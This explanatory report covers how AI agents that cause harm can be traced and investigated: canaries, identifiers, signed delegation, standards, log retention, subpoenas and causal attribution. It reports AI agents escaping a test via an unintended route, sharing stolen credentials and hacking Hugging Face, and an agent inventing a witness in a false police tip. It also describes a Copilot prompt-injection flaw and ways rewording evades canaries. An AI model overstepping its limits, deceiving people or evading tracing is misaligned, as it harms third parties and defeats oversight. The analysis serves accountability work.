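Some agents choose whom to contact and can't be reached on demand. To trace such an agent, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave canaries there, with an alert that records when something reads them. If the guess is wrong, the authority learns nothing but doesn't falsely accuse anyone.

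The reference code is a lexical canary, an exact string of characters. It works well when the deployer has nothing to hide, but a fraudster can run a program that rewords everything before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content, such as the purpose of a web page or the mood of a caller. Rewording usually leaves these intact, and removing them may also remove information the agent needs.

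One such property isn't enough to identify anyone, since many callers are angry. The authority therefore draws a secret set of *k* properties from a longer list and plants all of them. The host uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise the properties, and reports any session that contains at least *m* of the *k*. There are 98,280 ways to draw five properties from a list of 28, so a fraudster who knows the whole list still doesn't know which ones to remove.

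### How well canaries worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic twelve-turn conversations, web pages from a public archive, and fifteen purpose-built hacking challenges. When nothing filtered the agent's input, exact search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a hacking challenge.

The table shows results for semantic canaries with five planted properties. In the general rewording test, a program rephrased everything without access to the list of properties. In the targeted test, the program had the list and tried to replace each property it found.

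| Setting | Matches required | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting defeated the method in most conversations, which matters because scams happen in conversations. In a separate test with nine properties planted, rewriting also made the messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers. A scammer might tolerate that, although messages missing details such as the victim's name and bank balance are probably less persuasive.

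The number of properties planted matters as well as the number required. If the authority plants *k* properties and the host requires *m*, a fraudster escapes by removing at least *k* − *m* + 1 of them. Suppose a program reliably erases half the properties on the list without knowing which were planted. If the authority plants five from a list of 28 and the host requires four, the program has to erase at least two of the five, and by the paper's formula it escapes about 84% of the time. If the authority plants nine from a list of 30 and the host still requires four, the program has to erase at least six, and it escapes about 21% of the time.

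If 10,000 conversations are active during the search, a wrong-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong matches alongside the correct one. Requiring six properties out of nine lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches, but finds only 79% of marked conversations. The authority could repeat the test with a new secret draw. If errors were independent, fewer than one wrong conversation would be expected to match twice. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a long conversation that happens to contain many of the properties will tend to match every time.

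For these reasons, Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a ranked list for people to review, not as proof. They also want hosts to accept only authorised requests, limit how many they accept and record each one. A reference code doesn't have this weakness, because a random string is very unlikely to appear in two sessions by accident.

Some of the evidence is thin. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect, and the detection rates for hacking in the table come from only 28 marked sessions. The researchers also used small models that they ran themselves, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on a commercial host's live traffic.

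Searching should be practical, at least for exact codes. In a test with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. It therefore depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on how many the host has stored, and a host can split the search across many machines. Semantic canaries take more computation because the host has to run a classifier on every active session, but hosts already run similar checks for misuse.

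The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model, so it fails against anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. The host also has to keep account-linked logs for long enough, search them honestly and not warn the customer. Finally, someone has to notice the agent while it is still active, unless it has already read something distinctive that investigators can use as a canary later.

### Identifiers, signatures and registries

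Other schemes would make the agent identify itself, so that a victim has a name from the start. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. In the version Chan and colleagues developed, each identifier belongs to one instance of a system, roughly a single chat session, and comes with information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents and the agents it has created.

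The identifier is useful only if the recipient can check it. According to Chan and colleagues, the recipient must know that nobody altered the identifier on the way, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to this agent. The recipient also has to trust the issuer. Existing digital signatures can deal with most of this, but they can't show that the information was accurate when it was issued.

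Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, each through a different AI company. The telephone company records an identifier with every call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might get there anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers may only save time. They recommend limited trials of identifiers, mainly for large payments and contact with people, and would let agents without them keep using services.

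An identifier shows which agent acted but not whether anyone allowed it to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would add signed permission, using three digital tokens:

- a user token, which an identity provider such as Google issues to confirm who the person is, as in an ordinary login;
- an agent token, which describes the agent;
- a delegation token, which the person signs to connect the other two, with limits on what the agent may do and an expiry date.

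The furniture maker's clerk might authorise the agent to spend up to $500 a month on hinges. The supplier's website could check the tokens and refuse any order above the limit, and the supplier would know whom to call if something went wrong. The signature proves that the clerk authorised the agent, but not that the agent did what the clerk wanted. In court, it would also make it hard for the furniture maker to deny having sent the agent.

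A token or an identifier doesn't necessarily show who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry, similar to car registration, that would tie every agent to at least one identified person or company. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and the registry system could withdraw an agent's authority. The paper lists testing in practice and an analysis of possible attacks among its open questions. A registry also can't help with an agent whose deployer never registered it. Rens and Haller (2025), in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, suggest trace codes for another purpose, to reveal when many agents fail in a related way.

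### The state of the standards in 2026

The most concrete work is on signed web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a group working on automated visitors to websites. Meunier, of the internet company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are writing the group's main specification. In their design, an agent's provider publishes a cryptographic key at a web address and signs each request with the matching secret key. The website fetches the published key to check the signature.

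Meunier and Major (2026) state in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at a given address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission. An address belonging to a well-known company is a good lead on who runs the agent, but if the address is new, the signature only helps the website link later requests to the same party.

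The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group covers AI agents that visit websites meant for people. It excludes the identity of the user behind an agent, as well as connections between agents and the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. The group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026, but the signing specification was still a working draft on 1 September.

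Part of the delay comes from disagreement about the purpose. At a meeting in November 2025, several engineers asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). One warned that anybody can publish someone else's key at their own address. A related proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would let providers publish a card with an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. The hinge supplier could compare the flood of requests with the details on such a card.

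Standards for permission are less settled. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) want to adapt existing login and software-identity standards instead of inventing new ones. They include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta. Some of the standards they would build on are unfinished. Notes from a July 2026 IETF meeting show that engineers were still revising the format of credentials for software and hoped to finish it before the November meeting.

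NIST's cybersecurity centre has a project on the identity of software and AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the project and industry guidelines identify the same obstacle: there is no standard way to record a chain of delegation, in which a person authorises one agent and that agent authorises another. Without such a record, an investigator may be able to name the last agent in the chain but not the person who started it. Agent registries are at an even earlier stage. In April 2026, the W3C, which develops web standards, was still seeking five supporters to start a discussion group on them (*Proposed Group*, 2026).

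### Surveillance, anonymity and cost

Anything that lets investigators follow an agent also lets other people follow its user. An identity provider that confirms every login could see which services a person's agents visit and build a profile, as South and colleagues acknowledge. Chan and colleagues add that websites could track long-lived identifiers much as they do cookies, and that governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

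Technical fixes can reduce this risk. South and colleagues suggest giving each website a different pseudonym for the same user, or using credentials that reveal only the facts a website needs. Canaries go further, since nobody learns anything about an agent until somebody reports harm. But a canary request also searches many people's private sessions, even if only the host's software reads them. A government could use the same method to find out who asked an AI model about a banned book. The safeguards depend on who counts as an authority, which Chocron and colleagues leave largely to hosts and the law.

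Some engineers would rather keep agents anonymous. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) worry that websites will use identity to discriminate between agents. In their scheme, a trusted organisation checks each agent's operator and issues a credential. The agent can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and the website can still limit how many requests each agent makes. The IETF's group gave this proposal and the signing specification equal time on its July 2026 agenda.

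The anonymous scheme would have suited the hinge supplier well, because a limit of 100 requests an hour would have stopped the flood without anyone knowing about the furniture maker. It would be much less useful after a break-in, where one request can do the damage. Rescorla and Barnes accept that their scheme doesn't allow websites to audit an agent's behaviour or block a particular agent. An investigator would learn which organisation had issued the credential, but cryptography would prevent even that organisation from recognising the agent.

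Small deployers have a different complaint, which is that if websites require identifiers, people who run their own agents may have to choose between using a large AI company and being locked out. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that automated the issuing of the security certificates websites need. Model hosts could also issue the tokens for their customers. South and colleagues think this would require no change in how people use the product. The furniture maker would then have little to do, though it would depend even more on its model host.

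### Who would evade it

Fraudsters won't volunteer to make their agents traceable. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol is for honest clients, and that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. The IETF group's charter also excludes methods for telling unsigned agents from people, so a dishonest agent can pose as a person using a browser. People can also steal identifiers or lend them to others.

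The usual reply is that companies can make anonymity inconvenient where it is dangerous. A bank could refuse large transfers from agents without identifiers, and a telephone company could limit their calls. This would work only if they could recognise an agent, which is getting harder as agents become better at imitating people. Canaries work better because they don't depend on the deployer's honesty, but they only catch people who use a cooperative host.

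Evasion is a less serious objection when the harm is accidental. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't trying to hide their agents in 2026, and the furniture maker didn't know what its agent was doing. A scheme that identified only honest deployers would still help the people their agents harmed, provided the agents couldn't evade it.

### Would tracing have been faster in 2026?

The schemes would have made very different contributions to the Hugging Face inquiry and to the case of the false murder tip in Philadelphia.

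| Scheme | Hugging Face intrusion | False tip in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Probably faster, by about four days | No help, since the police had no reason to ask |
| Agent identifiers | Little help, since the agents used other people's credentials | Much faster, if the form recorded them |
| Signed delegation | Little help, for the same reason | Much faster, if the form asked for it |
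| Registry | Little help without an identifier to look up | Useful only with an identifier |
| Signed web requests | Little help, since the agents escaped by an unintended route | Much faster, if the website checked signatures |

OpenAI and Hugging Face in effect used a canary by accident. Chocron and colleagues count any long passage that is unique within the search window as a canary, and the stolen credentials were unique strings that the agents had read. OpenAI found them in the agents' files on 20 July, and Hugging Face recognised two of them. If Hugging Face had sent suitable strings to the main model hosts when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI might have found the match that day. But it would have had to search the records of its own tests as well as its customers' accounts, which the proposal doesn't clearly require.

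Identifiers could even have misled Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, on 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Anyone who relied on those credentials to trace the activity would have suspected the users. Signing requests would have helped only if OpenAI had added the signature at every exit from its network, including the one it didn't know about.

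In Philadelphia, Claude used the web through a process that Anthropic had set up. If that process had signed its requests, the police website could have recorded on 18 July that the tip came from an Anthropic agent. The police instead learned this from the company 81 days later.

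## Whether investigators can get the evidence they need

If the Philadelphia police had known on 18 July that the tip came from an Anthropic agent, they would have known whom to call but not why the agent had invented a witness. To find out why, they would have needed the agent's transcript, which only Anthropic had. People disagree about how investigators should get such records.

Those who trust existing powers point out that prosecutors, attorneys general and civil claimants can already subpoena documents, including ones that no legislator thought to list, and that companies risk punishment for destroying evidence. Others want the law to specify which records developers and deployers must keep and hand over, because a subpoena is useless if the company never made the record or has already deleted it.

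Even aviation investigators can lack the evidence they need. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in mid-air. The NTSB knew who had built the aircraft and could subpoena the company. Boeing's workers had opened the panel at the factory the previous September and refitted it without the bolts that held it in place. But Boeing could find no record of the work, and it had overwritten the security footage.

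### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would test each one. System factors come from how a developer built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, system prompt (standing instructions the developer adds to every session) and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had on that occasion. A cognitive error is a failure to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out properly. The term describes what the agent visibly did and doesn't assume a humanlike mind.

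In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices don't show whether Copilot mistook the email's commands for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two errors may need different fixes, and Copilot's reasoning text would help distinguish them.

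The table applies the framework to the Hugging Face intrusion, using facts from OpenAI's technical report. Several of these possible causes may have combined.

| Kind of cause | What may have happened | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System (training) | OpenAI trained the research model while agents had a message board and a route to the internet, so the model may have learned to use both | Training records, change logs, access to the model for experiments |
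| System (safeguards) | OpenAI ran the test without the filters and system prompts it uses in its products | System settings, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual (tools) | The package server had an unknown flaw, and many agents shared one credential | The server's version, access rules, error logs and stored files |
| Contextual (information) | Other agents' messages supplied credentials and methods of attack | The message board and everything each agent read |
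| Cognitive (understanding) | Agents didn't realise that Hugging Face's live systems were outside the test | Chain of thought, matched by time to the agents' actions |
| Cognitive (decision-making) | Agents realised it and went ahead | The same records |

LASST's complaint describes agents that called their own conduct unethical. Those agents belong in the last row if their reasoning text reflects how they chose their actions.

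Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of record, but only five can help identify a cognitive error: the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, the time stamps and other labels on the log, the system's settings, and access to the model itself. The last two mainly help investigators re-run an incident. So a company could hand over most of the list and still leave investigators unable to tell why an agent acted as it did.

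OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face on the same day that METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report, unlike the outside analysis, has "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", and no reasoning by employees. The outside analysis covers only 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the agents' first messages in May.

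### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues would have companies keep far more than they report. An incident report would name the exact model and version, link to its public documentation and describe the tools the agent could use. It would also include the activity log with sensitive details removed. The developer and deployer would keep fuller records for investigators who asked for them:

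- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding, with time stamps and anonymised user and session numbers;
- details of the training data and methods, and a log of changes for each new version;
- what the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before and after.

After a severe incident, investigators could also re-run the same version of the model under the same conditions, for example on the developer's premises. In the hinge case, the records of tool use might be enough, because they would show that the supplier's site accepted each order and then returned an error.

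The framework is about agents, and its list of records doesn't include messages between people. But much of the argument about OpenAI concerns its staff's decisions, and investigators would need emails, chat messages and interviews to understand them. Subpoenas work fairly well for that kind of evidence, since office messages usually exist whether or not a law requires companies to keep them. Setting retention rules in advance matters more for activity logs, which a company can routinely delete before anyone knows they are important.

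### What the law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems that automatically record events throughout the system's lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and it doesn't mention a chain of thought.

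The table gives the main retention rules in the EU and the United States.

| Rule | What a company must keep | For how long | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems, where the developer or deployer controls them | At least 6 months | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Same dates |
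| EU Code of Practice | Records of serious incidents | At least 5 years | August 2025, for developers that signed |
| California, SB 53 | Full versions of safety documents published with redactions | 5 years | 1 January 2026 |
| US duty to preserve evidence | Anything relevant to a lawsuit that the company can reasonably foresee | Until the case ends | Already applies |

The European minimum of six months may be too short. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, about seven months later. If it had kept its transcripts for only six months, it would have deleted the evidence a few weeks before it looked.

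Model hosts often keep customers' records for less time than that. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Under such an agreement, the host might have no records from the furniture maker's weekend when the supplier telephoned on Monday. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can get these agreements, and keeping logs longer when an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts.

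Technical standards could fill in what the Act leaves open. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project with a common format for recording model calls and tool use. By default, it leaves out the text of prompts and answers because they may be sensitive. That is sensible for everyday monitoring, but an investigator would see only that the agent called a tool, and not what the agent had read just before.

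Most of the agents described so far fall outside the European logging rules. Buying hinges isn't a high-risk use, and the research exemption may cover internal tests. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI mainly blames. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them, though no logging law clearly required it to.

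The American duty to preserve evidence covers internal tests, but only once a company can foresee a lawsuit or investigation. The fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about two weeks after it admitted its role, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A federal judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes its logs before anyone notices a break-in will usually face no penalty.

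### California's subpoena

OpenAI kept its records, so its dispute with California is mainly about whether the state can make it hand them over. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta served the subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. He sued 47 days later.

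The California Attorney General says in the complaint that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and still won't give details of every incident it knows about. OpenAI sent redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms.

OpenAI described its work since July as "extensive and transparent" in a statement to CNBC that Smalley quotes, citing its published reports and its notices to affected organisations. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

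Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish a great deal and still refuse much of what a subpoena demands. But in its statement, OpenAI lists what it chose to release and doesn't say that California received a full list of incidents. The number of documents also looks low. Duball reports that OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. If the few dozen redacted messages were copies of those notices, California didn't get all of them.

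But 47 days isn't long for a broad subpoena. Companies and officials often negotiate for weeks over which documents to produce first and what to black out. Without seeing OpenAI's written objections, outsiders can't tell whether the company was negotiating or stalling.

California could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. It sued instead, which gave it wider powers to obtain evidence through the courts, but OpenAI can contest the scope of each request and may first try to have the case dismissed. The AI Office in Brussels can threaten companies more directly, by fining them if they refuse an information request.

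Alabama has asked for even more. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the eighth of the state's sixteen requests covers every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The state issued the subpoena on 20 August and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer. The Attorney General defined "OpenAI" to include its parent companies, subsidiaries, board members and staff, so the company couldn't avoid a question by saying another part of the group held the answer.

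### Trade secrets and user privacy

Protecting trade secrets is rarely a good reason to withhold evidence from a court or regulator outright. A judge can let only the other side's lawyers and experts see sensitive documents, and regulators usually must keep what they receive confidential. A company may still have a fair case for redacting some details. A full transcript of the July attack could reveal how OpenAI trains its models and help a criminal repeat the attack.

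Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for outsiders who have no legal right to the evidence. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face reviews. OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it doesn't offer the same protection to staff who confide in METR.

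The scope and schedule that OpenAI set limited the outside review more than its redactions did. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

User privacy is a weak reason for withholding transcripts of ExploitGym, because no customer was using the agents. The transcripts contain other people's stolen credentials, but OpenAI can redact those. Privacy matters more when a customer's agent causes harm, since its log may contain private emails or medical details.

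Courts have some experience of this problem. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy promises. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September, and the court later made OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The hinge supplier would need only one agent's records from one weekend, so a judge could protect privacy much more easily.

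### Hiring forensic experts through lawyers

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers when it seeks legal advice. In American courts, a related rule partly protects documents people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. OpenAI can't make an activity log privileged by sending it to a lawyer, and an engineer who saw the message board in June can still be made to testify about it.

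An expert's analysis of the log may be harder to get than the log itself. After a data breach, lawyers often hire the forensic firm themselves, so that they can argue that its report is part of their legal work and can be withheld. Capital One tried this argument after a breach affecting about 100 million Americans, but in 2020 a court ordered it to hand the report over, concluding that the bank would have needed much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had already had a contract with the forensic firm, Mandiant, for similar work, and it shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. Target had more success in 2015 because it had run two investigations, one for its lawyers and one for ordinary business purposes.

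Lawyers have learned from these cases. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who work on data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, restrict who can see the findings, and sometimes ask them not to write a report. The company may then have trouble learning from its own breach.

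The same thing could easily happen with AI agents. Whether a claimant could see CrowdStrike's papers on the July attack would depend partly on who hired the firm, for what purpose, and who read the results. A law requiring a written analysis of the cause, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its signatories, would make it harder to avoid writing one.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

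Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when Cruise met officials the next day. Managers intended to play the video and let officials see for themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of written reports to the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

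Cruise's fines came later and were small. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials, not for how its car had driven. Losing the permits did the company much more harm. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

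The Cruise case gives some support to people who trust existing powers, because the facts came out within weeks and the company suffered for hiding them. But Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash, and there was also a victim, a video and several agencies that could compare what Cruise had told them. A developer whose agent escapes from a test may have no duty to report it, and the victim may not know that anything happened. The law used against Cruise punishes false statements, so it doesn't apply to a company that says nothing.

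OpenAI and Anthropic were much more forthcoming in 2026 than Cruise had been. Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, and it could probably have kept the January one secret. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of candour than a report of a public crash would be. It is weak evidence about other developers, because outsiders couldn't distinguish a company that found a similar break-in and kept quiet from one that had none.

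### Does fear of liability make people less candid?

Companies disclosed problems even after legal action in 2026, which gives some reason to doubt that lawsuits silence them. LASST sued OpenAI using OpenAI's own report, and ten days later Anthropic still published its account of the false murder tip. OpenAI also disclosed new problems in October, after California had served its subpoena. Both companies were under heavy public and political pressure by then, which may have outweighed their lawyers' advice.

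Medicine offers a more direct comparison, because American doctors face a much greater risk of lawsuits than Canadian ones. In a study published in 2006, Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 doctors in the two countries. The two groups had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors, and doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. But the survey measured what doctors said they believed, and many people are less honest after a mistake than their answers to a questionnaire would suggest.

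There is stronger evidence that liability affects what people write down. The lawyers Schwarcz and his colleagues studied still notified customers of breaches, as the law required, but limited the reports that might explain the breaches. In 2026, OpenAI similarly published long reports but gave California few documents. A company can choose the wording of its own published account and leave out awkward messages, but a subpoena can require it to hand over those messages.

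An engineer is more likely to worry about losing a job than about a civil penalty, and the three dismissals at OpenAI would add to that worry. Alabama's demand for names could too, even though the state may only want to find witnesses. The NTSB faced this problem after the Boeing accident. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators in March 2024 that pursuing the names of individual factory workers might discourage others from talking, and she instructed her staff to protect the workers' identities.

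A rule that kept incident reports out of court might persuade lawyers to allow a proper written analysis, but employees would also need a safe way to speak to investigators without their employer's permission.

### What evidence would settle the matter

California's lawsuit could show whether OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were a fair guide to its losses of control, if a court orders the company to hand over details of those it hasn't made public. The disclosures were a fair guide if the undisclosed incidents turn out to be minor, but the case for compulsory reporting becomes much stronger if they include serious break-ins that the victims never heard about.

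Investigators could find out whether retention rules are needed by counting how often they ask for a record that no longer exists. Each regulator could publish the number of missing activity logs, how old they were, and whether the company had deleted them on a schedule. Existing powers may be enough if most requests succeed, but better subpoenas won't help if logs are regularly gone after 30 days.

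Judging candour requires comparing what companies report with what their employees know, and a confidential channel like NASA's would make that possible. If engineers used it to describe many incidents that their companies had recorded but never reported, the companies would be holding back. If they described incidents that had never reached their own managers, the problem would be employees' fear of speaking up inside the company, and demanding its documents would not have revealed those incidents.

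## Whether the cause can be established from the records

If OpenAI gave California every transcript, server log and staff message from the summer of 2026, a court could follow what the agents did in great detail. It would still have to decide why they did it and whose decision caused the harm. Some computer scientists think much of this can be calculated from a secure log, using a precise definition of cause. The investigators who worked through the summer's transcripts are more cautious, because the agents' explanations of their own actions were often unreliable.

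### One outage and two agents

The usual legal test works well in the original hinge case. The supplier's system would have stayed up without the furniture maker's 400,000 requests, so those requests caused the outage.

A kitchen fitter's purchasing agent could have the same fault and flood the supplier with requests on the same Friday evening. If either flood alone were enough to bring the system down, each business could truthfully say that the outage would have happened without its agent's requests. Under the but-for test, neither would have caused it.

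The agents may also act at different times. Suppose the furniture maker's agent brings the site down on Friday night and the fitter's agent starts on Saturday, when the site is already down. The earlier flood of requests has pre-empted the later one, but the furniture maker can still argue that the supplier would have lost most of the weekend anyway. A log that counted requests without recording what each one did would make the two agents look equally responsible.

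An agent's failure to act is harder to find in the records than something it did. Suppose there is no kitchen fitter, but the furniture maker runs a second agent whose only job is to stop the purchasing agent after 50 failed orders, and the second agent never stops it. That failure helped cause the outage, but the activity log has no entry for it. An investigator would notice it only if they knew what the second agent should have done.

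Courts have faced similar problems with people. When two careless people's fires merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed, American courts generally hold both liable. In a 1948 case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he wasn't responsible. A similar rule would help the hinge supplier if it couldn't tell the two floods apart from its logs.

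### Grading responsibility from 0 to 1

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for tracing harm through teams of AI agents and robots that may belong to different companies. It takes four steps:

1. The operator defines the harm as a condition that a computer can check, such as "customers could not place orders for an hour".
2. The software discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as the fitter's requests on Saturday.
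3. It looks for the smallest set of acts or omissions whose reversal would have prevented the harm, holding some other facts as they were if necessary.
4. It re-runs the incident with those acts changed, and reports a cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.

Each cause gets a grade of 1 ÷ (*x* + *w*), where *x* is the number of acts or omissions reversed and *w* is the number of other facts held fixed. A single flood gets 1. If either of two floods was enough to cause the outage, preventing it means reversing both, so each gets ½. If the outage needed both a flood and a missing stop command, reversing either prevents it, so each gets 1. The grades don't always add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide the supplier's $45,000 between two businesses.

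Audita checks whether each agent broke a duty set in advance separately from whether it contributed to the harm, since either can be true without the other. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. Much of the answer therefore depends on the standard people must choose before the software runs.

To secure the log, each agent signs its messages with a cryptographic key and lists the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, the system computes a short code from the latest batch of messages and links it to the previous code. The manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator can hold copies of the code, which would no longer match the log if anyone altered a message. Deleting a message leaves a visible gap, and Audita then gives a range for each agent's responsibility instead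 of a single grade.

### Tests of automatic attribution

Earlier tools mostly asked a language model to read the log and name a culprit. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of failures by teams of agents that tests whether a tool can name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. According to Du and Chen, the best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

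Du and Chen repeated the test in 2026 on the benchmark's 184 logs, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. With the best prompting method, the model named the right agent 51.1% of the time, and with a different method it found the right step 33.7% of the time. A cut-down version of Audita, which could read the logs but not re-run anything, scored 40.8% for agents and 32.1% for steps. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the benchmark, which allows only one culprit per failure. In 58.7% of its cases, an agent with a duty to check or supervise the others stayed silent through the decisive error, but the answer key listed a different agent as the culprit.

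Audita did much better when it could re-run the incident. In one test, six agents worked together on school mathematics problems into which Du and Chen had introduced faults. Du and Chen scored each method by the total gap between its grades and the correct ones, so 0 was perfect. The average error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge and 0.159 for Audita, which did not see the correct answers to the problems. In at least 95% of the failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent that should have caught it.

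Another test used simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident reports. Audita graded every one correctly. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it named no culprit. The language models named one every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". Forged entries had no effect on the signed log, but in an unsigned copy they led to a finding against an innocent agent in all 450 trials.

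The benchmark defines the correct answer using the same theory of causation that Audita applies, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Audita's exact search is also slow. Each extra candidate cause doubles the computing time, which reaches about one second at eight candidates. At that rate 28 candidates would take about 12 days, and nobody could search all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face without first narrowing the list. Du and Chen haven't yet tested Audita on real robots or on a company's working systems.

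### Re-running an incident

An investigator can re-run an incident exactly only with a fixed model on a tightly controlled computer. Commercial models often give different answers to the same input, so repeating an incident usually shows only how often the outcome recurs.

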